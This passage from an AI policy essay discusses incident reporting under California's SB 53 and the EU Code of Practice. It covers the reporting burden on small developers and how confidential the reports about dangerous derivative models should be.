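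Reports could help legislators too. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, with input from groups including the open-source community. Evidence that models below the computing threshold were causing serious harm would be directly relevant to that recommendation.

Some reports would still lead to no action. The Code's form helps identify them because signatories must include any recommendations they have for the AI Office's response. If neither the reporter nor the authority can name anyone who could act, similar events probably belong in the yearly summary.

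### The burden on small developers

A university group or small company that publishes a model may have no lawyers and nobody assigned to read complaints. A reporting rule that covered every published model could lead such groups to stop publishing, which would deprive researchers of useful models and do little for safety.

The drafts limit the reporting burden mainly through the list of dangers. The developer of a small translation model would not have to report a new capability unless someone showed that the model posed a listed danger. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below the frontier. Hosting sites would do most of the work on derivatives, and organisations running agents would report their own incidents.

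Exempting small developers would be simpler but would miss those with dangerous models. SB 53's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need further legislation. The EU Code allows small and medium-sized companies exemptions from some reporting commitments, though they may still report voluntarily.

Some burden would remain, because a volunteer who received an alarming email might not know whether the evidence was credible and might reasonably fear a penalty for guessing wrong. An authority could reduce this fear by accepting a one-line notice with the email attached and by not fining small developers that send one in good faith. The authority would then have to check more of the evidence itself.

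### Publicity for dangerous derivatives

Because a public report could lead criminals to a dangerous derivative, the authority should keep individual reports confidential, as California does, and leave the names of derivatives out of its yearly summary.

Reports can't stay fully confidential, because hosting sites need to know which file to remove and security teams may need to test it. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the authority could give hosting sites only the file's fingerprint, and give defenders a description of the attack without saying where to find the model. It should also avoid storing the dangerous files unless investigators need them, since a collection of the most dangerous derivatives would be a target for theft.

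If a derivative already had 50,000 downloads and criminals were discussing it openly, a public warning would tell attackers little and could help thousands of potential victims. But if it had only 40 downloads, a warning could easily bring it more users than it had before.
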